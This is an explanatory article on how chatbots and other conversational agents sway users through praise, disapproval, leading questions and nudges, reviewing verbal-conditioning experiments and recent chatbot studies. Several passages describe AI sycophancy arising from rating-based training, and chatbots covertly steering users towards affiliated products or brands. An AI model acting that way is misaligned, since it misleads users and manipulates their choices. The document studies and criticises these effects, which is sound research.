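# How conversational agents influence users through praise, disapproval and gentle suggestion

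## What counts as subtle persuasion in a conversation?

Subtle persuasion in a conversation is influence that comes more from the manner of a reply than from any argument in it. A compliment, a lukewarm answer or a well-placed question can move a person towards one option even if nobody has argued for it. People often influence each other this way, and conversational agents can too. A conversational agent is any system that talks with people in text or speech, including voice assistants and talking robots. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational agent that runs on a large language model.

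Take an invented case. A woman tells a chatbot that she is choosing between a green velvet sofa and a grey one at the same price, and that she leans towards the green. The chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Wording | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | "Gorgeous choice. You clearly have an eye for colour." | How sure she is of the green, and perhaps how she sees her own taste |
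| Faint praise | "Green could work. The grey is a lovely, timeless piece." | Her ranking of the two, through contrast alone |
| Open disapproval | "I'd avoid the green. It will look dated in two years." | Her choice, or else her resolve to defend the green |
| Leading question | "Are you sure you won't get tired of it?" | Her confidence, since she now has to supply the doubts herself |
| Neutral list | "Velvet can fade in strong sun. Grey suits more wall colours; green gives a room a focus. How bright is the room?" | What she knows, and through that her choice |

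None of the five replies removes a sofa from sale or changes its price. The disapproving reply is the bluntest, but in one respect it is the easiest to answer, because it contains a claim (dated in two years) that she can dispute, while faint praise gives her nothing to dispute. The neutral list is only roughly neutral, because some consideration has to come first, and a list that mentions fading but leaves out how much she enjoys the colour favours grey.

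### The basic terms

Scholars disagree about how much the word "persuasion" covers. Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, reserve it for an intentional act of communication that excludes force and achieves private acceptance. By that standard, a salesman who praises a sofa to earn a commission is persuading his customer, but a chatbot that praises it because of a quirk in its training is not, even if the customer buys it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count output as persuasive if it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, a preference or a way of behaving. Their definition of such output doesn't mention intention. Because it includes strengthening a preference, praise for the sofa can count as persuasive even if it doesn't change how the customer ranks her options.

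Steering is the broader term. It means moving a person towards one option or view, whether or not anyone intended it.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that makes people more likely to choose one of them while leaving all of them open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea with the economist Richard Thaler, gives reminders, warnings, GPS directions and automatic enrolment as examples. Sunstein (2018) explains in *Misconceptions about nudges* that a tax or a fine does not qualify, because a nudge may not impose significant material incentives. Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024), in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, apply the idea to speech, where a nudge is a sentence that, for example, raises a doubt to make the listener reflect or mentions what responsible citizens do. The question about getting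 tired of green is a nudge that raises a doubt. The classification these researchers work from also includes deception, which is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's view that nudges are generally transparent.

Evaluative feedback is anything an agent says that marks a user's taste, choice or opinion as good or bad, including faint praise. It overlaps with nudging, but either can occur without the other. An agent that names the grey sofa first is nudging the user without evaluating anything. A compliment on her eye for colour is evaluative feedback but not a nudge, because it presents no option. The compliment may still influence her later, since El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and flattery among the features that help a system build trust and rapport. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person. Accounts differ over what makes it wrongful; *DISARM-ing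 the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, stresses covertness and the use of emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

The last term to define is "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, a ranking of one thing against another. "I'd rather have the green" therefore expresses a preference, but "Green is nice" does not. In everyday speech, people use the word for several different rankings. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates enjoying one thing more than another from judging it better, from favouring it (as a hiring rule may favour some applicants) and from simply choosing it. The woman might enjoy the green sofa more, judge the grey one better overall because she has a dog, and buy the grey. She would then prefer grey in her judgement and her purchase,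 but green in her enjoyment. A taste, in the sense that matters for long-term influence, is a lasting preference about what one enjoys.

### Four things that may change

A reply can change what the woman says, what she chooses, what she likes and how sure she is. One of these can change without the others, and much of the confusion about persuasive chatbots comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

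Social psychologists have long distinguished what people say from what they like. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on half a century of work that began with the difference between public conformity and private acceptance. He calls it "compliance" when someone accepts influence to get a favourable reaction, for instance to win approval or avoid disapproval. People tend to comply only where the other party can observe them. So if the woman tells the chatbot that grey is probably wiser, and an hour later tells her sister that she is having the green, the chatbot has changed only what she says to it.

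A deeper kind of change is what Kelman calls internalization, in which a person accepts an idea because it fits values she already holds. If she hates waste and learns that velvet fades, her new view of the green sofa should outlast the conversation. Between the two he places identification, in which she accepts influence to keep up a relationship that is part of how she sees herself, and the change lasts as long as that relationship is on her mind. This could happen with a companion chatbot she talks to every evening. But Kelman designed his model for influence between people, and experiments are needed to find out how much people want the approval of software.

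What she chooses can also differ from what she likes. She may buy the grey sofa because the conversation has worn her down, or because grey seems the safer recommendation, and still like green velvet as much as ever. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Economists have largely not adopted his definition, and it would be a serious problem here because it would erase the difference between a chatbot that sold her a grey sofa and one that made her like grey.

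Certainty is the easiest of the four to overlook. In an interview with MacBride (2015), the psychologist Zakary Tormala describes two people who both rate an airline 3 out of 10, one after many flights and the other after only one. The frequent flyer is more certain of her rating, and Tormala says this makes people more likely to act on an attitude, defend it and resist attempts to change it. Hearing that others agree can increase certainty, and so can gentle pushback if it leads people to defend their position. The leading question in the table might therefore make the woman surer of her green sofa. An observer who recorded only which sofa she favoured would see no effect from either the praise or the question.

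### What dialogue adds to an advertisement or a ranked list

Shops and advertisers steered people long before chatbots existed. According to Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, chatbots differ mainly in what they can do within a single exchange. A search advertisement depends on keywords and a ranked list on past behaviour, and neither can respond to an objection the customer has just typed. *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025) likewise distinguishes conversational recommenders from traditional ones by the expression of preferences and feedback in real time. If the woman answers the point about fading by saying that her room faces north, a chatbot instructed to sell the grey sofa can drop that point and bring up dog hair.

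Werner and colleagues also describe how a conversation can create a wish the user did not have at the start. In their example, a user is planning a weekend trip nearby. The chatbot remarks on the unpredictable local weather, adds that more attractive places with stable weather are a short flight away, and directs the user to an affiliated travel agent. A capable human salesperson could do the same, but Werner and colleagues see a difference in scale, since a single system can hold such conversations with millions of people at once. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long exchanges can influence users in small steps, some of which they may not notice.

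Dialogue also shapes preferences as it draws them out. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that many users do not arrive with complete preferences for an agent to collect. The woman knows her budget, so the agent need only ask for it. She may have to see examples before she knows how she feels about a deep seat or a dark green. She can't have a view on the fabric's resistance to wear until somebody explains how manufacturers rate it. Saracay and colleagues write *F* for the set of all the features she might care about, and *S<sub>t</sub>* for the subset on which she has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. When the recommendations arrive, she can judge them only by the features in that subset.

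Their model assumes that the user has an ideal item from the start, even if she cannot yet describe it, so a conversation can reveal what she wants but never change it. This simplification is reasonable for testing whether an agent is helpful, but it excludes much of the problem of steering. Some of the problem remains even under this assumption. Suppose the grey fabric wears better and the green sofa has the more comfortable seat. An agent that explains wear ratings but never mentions seats has taught her something true and helped her form a real preference, but it has also made her more likely to choose grey.

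How worrying this is depends on what kind of gap her preferences had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that further reflection would fill in exactly one way from gaps that it could fill in several ways, where the outcome is undetermined. If reflection would always have led her to the green sofa, good questions help her discover this and bad ones mislead her. If her preference was still open, the questions help to settle it, and there is no "true" choice to check the result against. The two cases look much the same to an observer.

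The last difference is that a conversational agent can give advice and promote products in the same voice. Advertisements beside search results are usually labelled, but a shop may rank its products by expected revenue without telling anyone. In a conversation, the agent can answer her question about fading and recommend a particular brand in consecutive sentences, with the same friendly tone. Werner and colleagues warn that users may be unable to tell information from steering. They also point out that the steering may be unintended, since a model may favour certain products because its training data over-represents them.

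### Where a chatbot gets its manner

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or fragment of a word is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At this stage it has no settled manner and can continue a furniture catalogue or an argument on an internet forum about equally well.

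A chatbot's manner comes largely from further training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes training a base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that score highly. These scores often come from human ratings. Typically, people compare two replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that contain a compliment, compliments can become more frequent, even if nobody writes a rule favouring them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted, can arise in this way.

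A company can also shape a chatbot's manner after training through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the apps for its chatbot Claude use one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and leaves others unpublished. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suggests that the published prompts often amount to a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. A furniture shop that builds an assistant on another company's model can write its own system prompt, and a single line about showing enthusiasm for the velvet range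 would be enough to produce the warm praise in the table. The same praise could come from the ratings or from the catalogues in the training text, and the woman cannot tell from the reply which of these produced it.

### How researchers measure an effect

Records of ordinary conversations are poor evidence of influence because chatbots adapt to their users. If a chatbot praises the green sofa mainly when people already sound keen on it, people who receive praise will buy more green sofas even if the praise has no effect. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to get either the praise or the neutral list. Both groups then contain similar proportions of keen and doubtful buyers, so any difference in purchases too large to be chance can be attributed to the replies.

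Effects on choices are usually measured in percentage points. If 50 per cent of people pick the green sofa after the neutral list and 62 per cent pick it after warm praise, the effect is 12 percentage points. This is also a relative increase of 24 per cent, which sounds more impressive but describes the same result. Whether to believe the result depends on the number of people. With 100 in each group, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eleven. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never do so.

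Ratings of liking or certainty need a different unit because studies use different scales, such as 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Researchers often divide the change in the average rating by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's ratings differ. On many scales, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the average liking for the green sofa is 60 out of 100, the SD is 20, and praise raises the average to 64, the effect is 0.2 SD. That shift would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 58 per cent of it. The average would rise by the same amount if everyone moved by 4 points or if one person in five moved by 20 and the rest stayed the same.

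The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. Suppose again that 62 per cent of buyers choose the green sofa when the chatbot praises it and 50 per cent choose it after the neutral list, and that 40 per cent choose it when the chatbot praises the grey one. The effect of praising green is then 12 percentage points compared with the neutral list, but 22 points compared with praising grey.

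## How can praise and agreement change what a person says and thinks?

Psychologists studied the influence of praise and agreement decades before chatbots existed. William Verplanck, then at Harvard, ran the best-known early experiment. In *The Control of the Content of Conversation* (1955), he borrowed an idea from animal research, where a rat that gets food for pressing a bar will press it more often. He treated stating an opinion as the bar press and a listener's agreement as the food. Psychologists use the term verbal conditioning for changing how often a person says a certain kind of thing by responding to it with approval.

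### Half an hour of agreement

Seventeen students on Verplanck's course in the psychology of learning acted as experimenters. They started seemingly ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, but also an uncle and a stranger. They talked in student rooms and restaurants, and once over the telephone, about anything from holidays to Marxism and Liberace. Nobody told the 24 people they were in an experiment. The students kept count with marks that looked like doodles.

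For 17 of the subjects, the conversation had three ten-minute periods. During the first, the student counted opinions without reacting to them. During the second, the student either agreed with every opinion ("You're right", or a nod and a smile) or paraphrased it. During the third, the student either disagreed with every opinion or stopped responding. The median share of statements that counted as opinions rose from 0.32 to 0.56, then fell to 0.33.

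Conversations might become more opinionated after ten minutes and less so after twenty regardless of how the listener responds, so Verplanck changed the order for the other seven subjects, starting with agreement, then silence, then agreement again. Their median share of opinions fell from 0.57 to 0.30, then rose to 0.60. All 24 people stated a larger share of opinions under agreement or paraphrase than in the period just before it, and 21 of them stated a smaller share once it stopped. If each person had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 24 going up would have been about 1 in 17 million.

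People did not talk more overall. In the group of 17, the median rate stayed between 5.2 and 5.7 statements a minute, but a typical speaker went from roughly 17 opinions in ten minutes to roughly 32.

The change was in how often people stated opinions, and Verplanck identified an opinion by its opening words, such as "I think", "I believe" or "It seems to me". A man who said "Liberace is dreadful" in the first period and "I think Liberace is dreadful" in the second would have become more opinionated by this measure without changing his mind. Verplanck did not measure what his subjects believed before or after. The students also agreed with every opinion, whatever its content, so they weren't pushing anyone towards a particular view. To steer a buyer towards a grey sofa, a listener would have to approve of some opinions and not respond to others.

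In the third period, a few subjects got angry, others "marshalled the facts" or changed the topic, and seven left or fell silent before the ten minutes were up. Verplanck seems to have expected this kind of reaction. In his instructions for a related classroom exercise, *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, he asks experimenters to write down any aggressive behaviour they see once the approval stops.

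### Whether to trust the counts

The students who held the conversations also counted the opinions, and they knew what result their teacher hoped for. Only one of the 17 managed to use a tape recorder. They had to decide during the conversation where one statement ended and the next began. When one student counted for two different people, those two tended to have similar speaking rates (a rank correlation of 0.65), which suggests that the figures partly reflect who did the counting. Agreeing also interfered with the counting, because each "You're right" marked the end of a statement, while a student who stayed silent had to find the boundaries without that help.

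Verplanck considered whether students had made up their data and rejected the possibility "without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results. Nathan Azrin, William Holz, Roger Ulrich and Israel Goldiamond were more skeptical. In 1961 they published a repetition of the experiment, again with students as experimenters, and the students reported the expected results. When questioned later, students admitted that they had departed from the procedure and invented data.

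This shows that Verplanck's procedure can produce his result even when the effect he reported is absent, though it does not prove that his students did the same. There is also independent evidence that people cheat when collecting data is awkward. *Artifacts in Behavioral Research* describes a study in which Hyman and his associates hired 15 survey interviewers, sent them to interview actors without telling them, and secretly taped the interviews. When the actor played a hostile, uncooperative bigot, four of the 15 made up a great deal of what they reported. There was less cheating with an easier respondent. Staring blankly at a roommate for ten minutes is awkward too, and three of the 20 students in Verplanck's class said they were unable to do the experiment.

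The one-in-17-million figure rules out luck, but the main worry is the quality of the records. Verplanck's numbers are best treated as a plausible demonstration, and the case for verbal conditioning has to rest on better-recorded experiments.

### Whether people notice

Verplanck reported that none of his subjects realised what was happening. He adds in a footnote that he once described the experiment in casual conversation to someone who then tried it on him successfully, and that he was "quite unaware".

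In an experiment by Joel Greenspoon, people said whatever words came to mind. The experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, and people began to say more plural nouns. Wilson and Verplanck (1956), in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, write that Greenspoon's subjects could report neither the murmur nor the change in their own behaviour. Wilson and Verplanck ran two short experiments to find out when this happens and how the change in a person's words relates to what that person can report.

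One explanation is that approval automatically strengthens a way of speaking, much as food strengthens an animal's bar-pressing. If so, a listener could shape someone's talk without that person having any chance to object. The competing explanation is that people use the "mmm-hmm" to work out what the experimenter wants and then decide to provide it, which would mean that this kind of influence needs the speaker's cooperation.

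Good evidence supports the puzzle account. Much of the research used a task devised by Charles Taffel, in which people make up sentences from a verb and a choice of pronouns, and the experimenter says "good" whenever a sentence starts with, say, "I" or "we". *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports an experiment of this type that used a new, objective test of whether subjects had grasped the rule, because critics had found fault with the usual interviews. Only the subjects who had grasped it used the approved kind of sentence more often. Longer exposure didn't produce more of those sentences either, although it should have if each "good" slightly strengthened the tendency to use them.

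Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer thought that such experiments were biased towards this answer. A student in a laboratory who hears "good" after some sentences and silence after others will naturally look for the rule. So Rosenfeld and Baer swapped the roles. The real subject was an interviewer who believed that he was the experimenter and that his job was to reinforce a certain movement in the person he was interviewing. That person was working for the researchers, and made the movement only after the interviewer used a particular verbal prompt. Because the interviewer hoped to see the movement, it rewarded him for using that prompt. The interviewee reversed the interviewer's preference between prompts seven times.

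Repeated reversals are strong evidence of control, because a person's habits would otherwise be unlikely to switch back and forth on someone else's schedule. In a follow-up published in 1970, Rosenfeld and Baer replaced the interviewee with a tape recording, so that no human partner could reveal the conditioning through tone of voice or a smile. The conditioning worked again and still went unnoticed. Because the recording shaped what a person said to it, it was about as close to a conversational agent as the technology of 1970 allowed.

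These experiments involved very few people, and the behaviour was trivial, since an interviewer has no reason to care which of two prompts he uses. Still, the results are more compatible with the evidence for the puzzle account than they first appear. People who are looking for a rule change when they find it, but people whose attention is elsewhere may change without finding one. Someone who asks a chatbot about sofas is thinking about sofas, so she is more like Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer than like a student with a stack of sentence cards. But she also cares which sofa she gets, which should make her harder to influence.

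### From words to attitudes

A person who says something more often may or may not come to believe it. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, published two years before Verplanck's paper, Kelman (1953) examined when outward conformity turns into acceptance. This work led to his distinction between compliance and internalization.

Kelman's subjects were 246 seventh-grade pupils at a school in New Haven, Connecticut. Most children of that age preferred superhero comics such as *Superman* to jungle comics such as *Tarzan*. A visitor to each class argued that jungle comics were better reading for younger children, and the pupils then wrote short essays giving their own views. Kelman varied the reward for agreeing with the visitor. Some classes heard nothing about a reward, others heard that only a few of the pupils who agreed would get one, and the rest heard that everyone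 who agreed would get one.

About a week later, a different experimenter asked the pupils to rate comics of both kinds. Their usual teacher was in the room, and the experimenter did not mention the earlier visit, so a pupil who had only been pretending to agree had little reason to continue. The guaranteed reward made agreement most attractive, but it changed the pupils' opinions less than the uncertain reward did.

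Kelman's theory was about what people tell themselves while they conform. A pupil writing in favour of *Tarzan* might think of further reasons why *Tarzan* is good, which Kelman called supporting responses, or might think that the exercise is silly, which he called an interfering response. He expected supporting responses when people like the person influencing them and feel free to choose, and interfering responses when they are under heavy pressure. If he was right, a light compliment could change an attitude more than a prize would, because the person would still feel that the opinion is her own. However, Kelman did not test compliments, and his pupils had also heard an argument.

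Chester Insko came closer to testing approval alone. In his 1965 study, *Verbal Reinforcement of Attitude*, students at the University of Hawaii answered questions by telephone about a proposal to hold an extra Aloha Week, a local festival, in the spring. The interviewer said "good" to some students when they favoured the idea and to others when they opposed it. About a week later, the students filled in a questionnaire in class about local issues, including the festival. Those praised for favouring the idea viewed it more favourably than those praised for opposing it.

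The delay makes this much better evidence than Verplanck's. The students no longer had an interviewer to please, the setting was different, and the measure was a written opinion instead of a count of phrases. The result is still modest, because few students would have had firm views on an extra festival, and a week is a short time for an attitude to last.

To explain how a single word could do this, Insko and Robert Cialdini later proposed that people infer from "good" what the interviewer thinks, and move towards that view if they like the interviewer. Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, tested the first part of this explanation with 90 women at Ohio State University. Another student, who was secretly working with the researchers, interviewed each woman about pay television. Beforehand, a third of the women saw a questionnaire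 on which the interviewer had apparently marked an extremely favourable view of pay television, and a third saw an extremely unfavourable one. The rest were given no information about the interviewer's view.

In all three groups, women who heard "good" after favourable answers judged the interviewer to be more in favour of pay television than women who heard it after unfavourable answers. This was true even of those who had already read the interviewer's supposed position and recorded it on a separate scale. Listeners seem to take "good" as a statement of the speaker's opinion, which can partly override a written statement.

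Approval has not always changed people's attitudes. In *Does Sincerity Matter?*, Shapiro (1981) had 20 student assistants put a questionnaire about family life to 40 other students. Each assistant showed approval of more authoritarian answers with one student and of more democratic answers with another. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (*t* = 1.73, where a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 2.09). When approving of democratic answers, assistants who held democratic views themselves shifted people further than those who did not, which Shapiro interpreted as an effect of sincerity.

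In a second experiment, 80 assistants each listened to another student argue about a current political proposal and approved of either the arguments for it or the arguments against it. The students' attitudes did not measurably change, and the assistants' sincerity made no difference. Shapiro suspected that the conversations called for too few statements, about a sixth as many as the family questionnaire. He also noted that the political issue was less personal to the students and that the attempt to change their attitudes was more obvious. Together, Insko's and Shapiro's results suggest that approval can change an attitude under favourable conditions but does not do so reliably.

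### Praise from a machine

All of this evidence concerns approval from people, apart from one tape recording that passed for a person. Most users know that software has no friendship to offer and no social standing. Yet in the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford found that people often apply social rules to computers, even when they would deny doing so. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the ratings than when a different computer did. This politeness is the kind of public conformity that Kelman described.

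It is doubtful that this still happens with ordinary desktop computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that the effect was gone. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Chatbots that speak fluently and remember details about the user give people far more to respond to than desktop computers did, so neither result establishes how people treat chatbots.

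In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer and suggest questions that would improve it. Some received praise that they believed reflected the quality of their suggestions. Others received praise that they had been told was unrelated to their suggestions, which Fogg and Nass called flattery. The rest received plain, generic feedback.

Compared with people who received plain feedback, those in the flattery group felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who believed their praise was sincere. With only 41 participants in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery, so it does not show that the two are equally powerful. It does show that people can discount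 a compliment in principle and still be pleased by it. Fogg and Nass measured feelings and self-assessments but did not test whether flattery changed anyone's preferences.

More recent work has looked for effects that last beyond the session. In *Two is better than one*, Shiomi, Okumura and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Japan practise tapping a short sequence of keys as quickly and accurately as they could. After each of 12 trials, either a 28-centimetre robot or an animated version of it on a screen made a comment. Some students heard only neutral remarks, such as how many trials remained. Others heard two sentences of praise, either from one agent or split between two. The next day, the students expected a different task but repeated the same one without praise.

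Everyone improved overnight, which is normal for a skill of this kind. Without praise, average scores rose by about 3 or 4 per cent. With praise from one agent they rose by 6 to 8 per cent, and with praise from two agents by 12 to 15 per cent. Whether the agent was a physical robot or a picture on a screen made no significant difference.

The advantage of a second agent is less clear than it appears from these percentages. Students praised by two agents had scored lower at the end of the first day than those praised by one, so they had more room to improve. Among students who saw the agents on a screen, those with two agents still finished slightly behind those with one (162 against 168). The evidence that praise helps is stronger, because students who received no praise also started with fairly low scores but improved much less.

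Shiomi and colleagues give good reason to think that a machine's praise can have a measurable effect a day later. But everyone in their experiment wanted to tap their fingers faster, and the praise helped them do it. Praise might be useless for changing what someone wants, even if it helps them practise.

### Why approval might work

These effects have at least four explanations, which make different predictions about how long an effect lasts and what would undo it.

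The simplest explanation is that approval feels good, so people do more of whatever brings it. This fits the fact that Verplanck's subjects returned to their starting level within ten minutes of losing the approval. If it is right, a chatbot's influence should fade soon after the conversation ends. Pleasure alone doesn't explain everything, though. In the robot experiment, the scores of students praised by two agents rose more than those of students praised by one, but the students didn't report feeling any happier.

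Approval also carries information. If a chatbot tells a buyer that green velvet is a gorgeous choice, and she thinks the chatbot knows about furniture, it is reasonable for her to become a little more confident. *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement* reports an experiment that fits this account. Thirty people said words aloud while the researchers tried to increase the number of nouns for living things. People learned faster if they heard "mmm-hmm" for the right kind of word and "huh-uh" for the wrong kind than if they heard only "mmm-hmm". Although "huh-uh" is unpleasant to hear, it helps the speaker work out what the listener wants.

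If praise influences people by giving them information, then learning that it was empty should cancel its effect. A buyer who discovers that the chatbot calls every sofa gorgeous has no reason to trust its opinion of the green one. But the flattered players in Fogg and Nass's study knew from the start that their praise meant nothing, and it still improved their mood and their view of their own performance. Something besides information must have affected them, even if information accounts for most of the effect when people choose between products.

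Praise and agreement may work through liking, since people warm to those who agree with them and then give more weight to their opinions. Ostrom and Goldstein relied on this in their interviews. They gave each woman a faked questionnaire on which her interviewer shared 8 of her 10 self-descriptions and 6 of her 7 attitudes, because earlier research had found that similarity increases attraction. Verplanck similarly speculated that someone who agreed with everything a stranger said might gain other kinds of control over the stranger. If so, praise or agreement on one subject could increase influence on another. For example, a chatbot that agreed with a user about films for a week might then have more influence over her choice of sofa.

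The remaining explanation is that people learn their attitudes partly by listening to themselves. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s and 1970s that when our feelings about something are weak or unclear, we infer them from our own behaviour, much as an observer would. Suppose a chatbot responds warmly each time the woman praises the grey sofa, so she praises it more. If she sees no outside reason for having said those things, she may conclude that she likes grey.

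This would explain Kelman's result, since a pupil who is certain of a reward has an obvious reason for what he wrote and needn't conclude that he believes it. Self-inference should likewise be weakest when the chatbot's approval is most blatant, because a user can then think "I only said that because it kept flattering me" instead of concluding that she believes what she said. It would also be the most durable of the four mechanisms, because the user's reasons are her own and remain after she has forgotten the chatbot's replies.

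## What happens when an agent questions or disapproves of a choice?

Some of Verplanck's subjects got angry when the agreement stopped, and a conversational agent that criticizes a choice could provoke the same reaction. It could also make the user reconsider, and she might be glad of that later.

The effect of disapproval may depend heavily on what the agent criticises. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on excessive compliments from language models, separates praise of the person ("You're brilliant") from praise of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Disapproval has similar targets. "You have no eye for colour" criticises the buyer, while "The green will look dated" criticises the sofa. "Are you sure you won't get tired of it?" doesn't explicitly criticise either, but the buyer may well hear it as criticism.

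### A comment on the dinner order

In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024), 30 people at the University of Luxembourg ordered three-course meals from a voice agent called Food Genie. A researcher secretly operated the agent by playing phrases in a synthetic voice. Each course had two options, and each person ordered three times.

During the first order, the agent made no comment and only asked at the end whether the person wanted to change anything. The other two orders came in random sequence. In one, the agent said, without being asked, that a dish the person had just chosen was high in cholesterol, and asked whether they would like to reconsider. In the other, it waited until the person had chosen everything and then offered feedback. Everyone accepted, and the agent told them that one dish was high in salt and asked whether they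 would like to reconsider.

People changed their selections and asked to hear the options again more often with either kind of comment than with none. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01 for the solicited comment and *p* < 0.001 for the unsolicited one), but the *p*-values don't measure how many dinners changed. The two kinds of comment did not differ significantly from each other. Dubiel and colleagues report more frequent changes but, somewhat inconsistently, write elsewhere that feedback may not directly translate into people changing their minds. The design also has a weakness, because people always placed the order without comment first. They had already practised by the time they heard a comment, and may have been more at ease about asking for things again.

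The comments made the agent seem more persuasive but less confident. On 7-point scales, its persuasiveness rose by 0.93 points with the unsolicited comment and 0.67 with the solicited one, while its apparent confidence fell by just over half a point with each. Dubiel and colleagues attribute the rise in persuasiveness to the commenting agent giving a reason to reconsider, which the silent one did not. They do not explain the drop in confidence. The voice was the same throughout, so the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps an agent sounds unsure when it accepts an order and then questions it.

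Asking permission before commenting made little difference to how people rated the agent or how long they paused, though all 11 people who stated a preference preferred the solicited comment. Six called the unsolicited comment intrusive and impolite, and another nine people noticed no difference. On an 11-point scale, people rated the agent's behaviour one point less appropriate when it commented unasked than when it made no comment. The solicited comment lowered the rating by 0.73 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People also paused longer before answering the question about reconsidering than they had in the first order, by about 0.7 seconds if the comment was unsolicited and 0.6 seconds if it was solicited. Only the first increase was significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

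A request for permission can also create pressure. Some participants felt guilty and followed the advice to avoid upsetting the agent. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of permission from the effect of timing, because the comment made with permission came only after people had chosen a whole meal.

Both comments were about the food, not the person eating it, and most people found them relevant. But 11 of the 30 found the feedback patronising, and eight felt judged. One of them asked, "Why are you saying bad things about food I am going to eat?"

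### Hints that contain no criticism

An agent can invite users to reconsider an opinion without criticising it. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, analysed the work of 282 people in Japan who used a chatbot to form opinions on policies such as a carbon tax or a charge for ambulances. A plain chatbot only answered their questions. An "expositive" one added a line on what a supporter and an opponent of the policy might think. A "suggestive" one added that some people would support the policy and others would oppose it, without giving their reasons.

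The missing reasons led people to spend more time on each policy and ask more questions. They spent an average of 680 seconds per policy with the suggestive chatbot, 567 with the plain one and 532 with the expositive one. They asked the suggestive chatbot 4.3 questions, against about 3.5 for each of the others. Their written opinions were 13 per cent longer than those of people who used the plain chatbot, and covered more of the considerations that Yamamoto's group had listed for each policy (47 per cent against 42).

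People with the expositive chatbot also covered 47 per cent, although their difference from people with the plain chatbot was not significant. So withholding the reasons made people work longer, but it probably did not give them a broader view than supplying the reasons would have. Yamamoto also tried a version with links that users could click to see the missing opinions. People with this version asked still more questions, mostly by clicking, but spent about as long on the task as people with the plain chatbot.

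Yamamoto's hints pointed in both directions, but a doubt about the green sofa would start the buyer's extra thinking from a possible fault in green, which seems likely to favour grey. Yamamoto's experiment didn't test this, because it measured effort and breadth, not which side people took. Second thoughts don't necessarily make people less happy with a choice. Dubiel and colleagues found no significant drop in people's satisfaction with their meals after either comment.

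### When people push back

Reactance is resistance to influence that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. It can go beyond irritation, since a person who is told not to have a burger may want it more.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people in the United States to imagine that they were about to act against a recommendation, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about their plan, and the chatbot tried to correct the plan in one of three styles. In the "verbal leakage" style, it let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself. People rated their reactions from 1 to 7.

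| Style | Example | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You should not buy a new larger television." | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal…" | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Verbal leakage | "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to…" | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The leaked disapproval contained no order, yet people found it about as irritating and threatening to their freedom as the blunt command. This suggests that a chatbot can provoke reactance by its tone alone. But the reactions were mild, and even the blunt chatbot's average anger rating was well below the middle of the scale.

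Half of the conversations were about choices that affect the public good, such as taking a flight or watering plants with a hosepipe. The direct style came closest to moralising in these conversations, and its persuasiveness averaged 2.39 there, compared with 2.84 in conversations about the person's own diet, sleep or money. The polite style scored about the same in both. The polite chatbot also often gave a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct one tended to give bare instructions, so some of the difference in persuasiveness may come from the reasons rather than the politeness.

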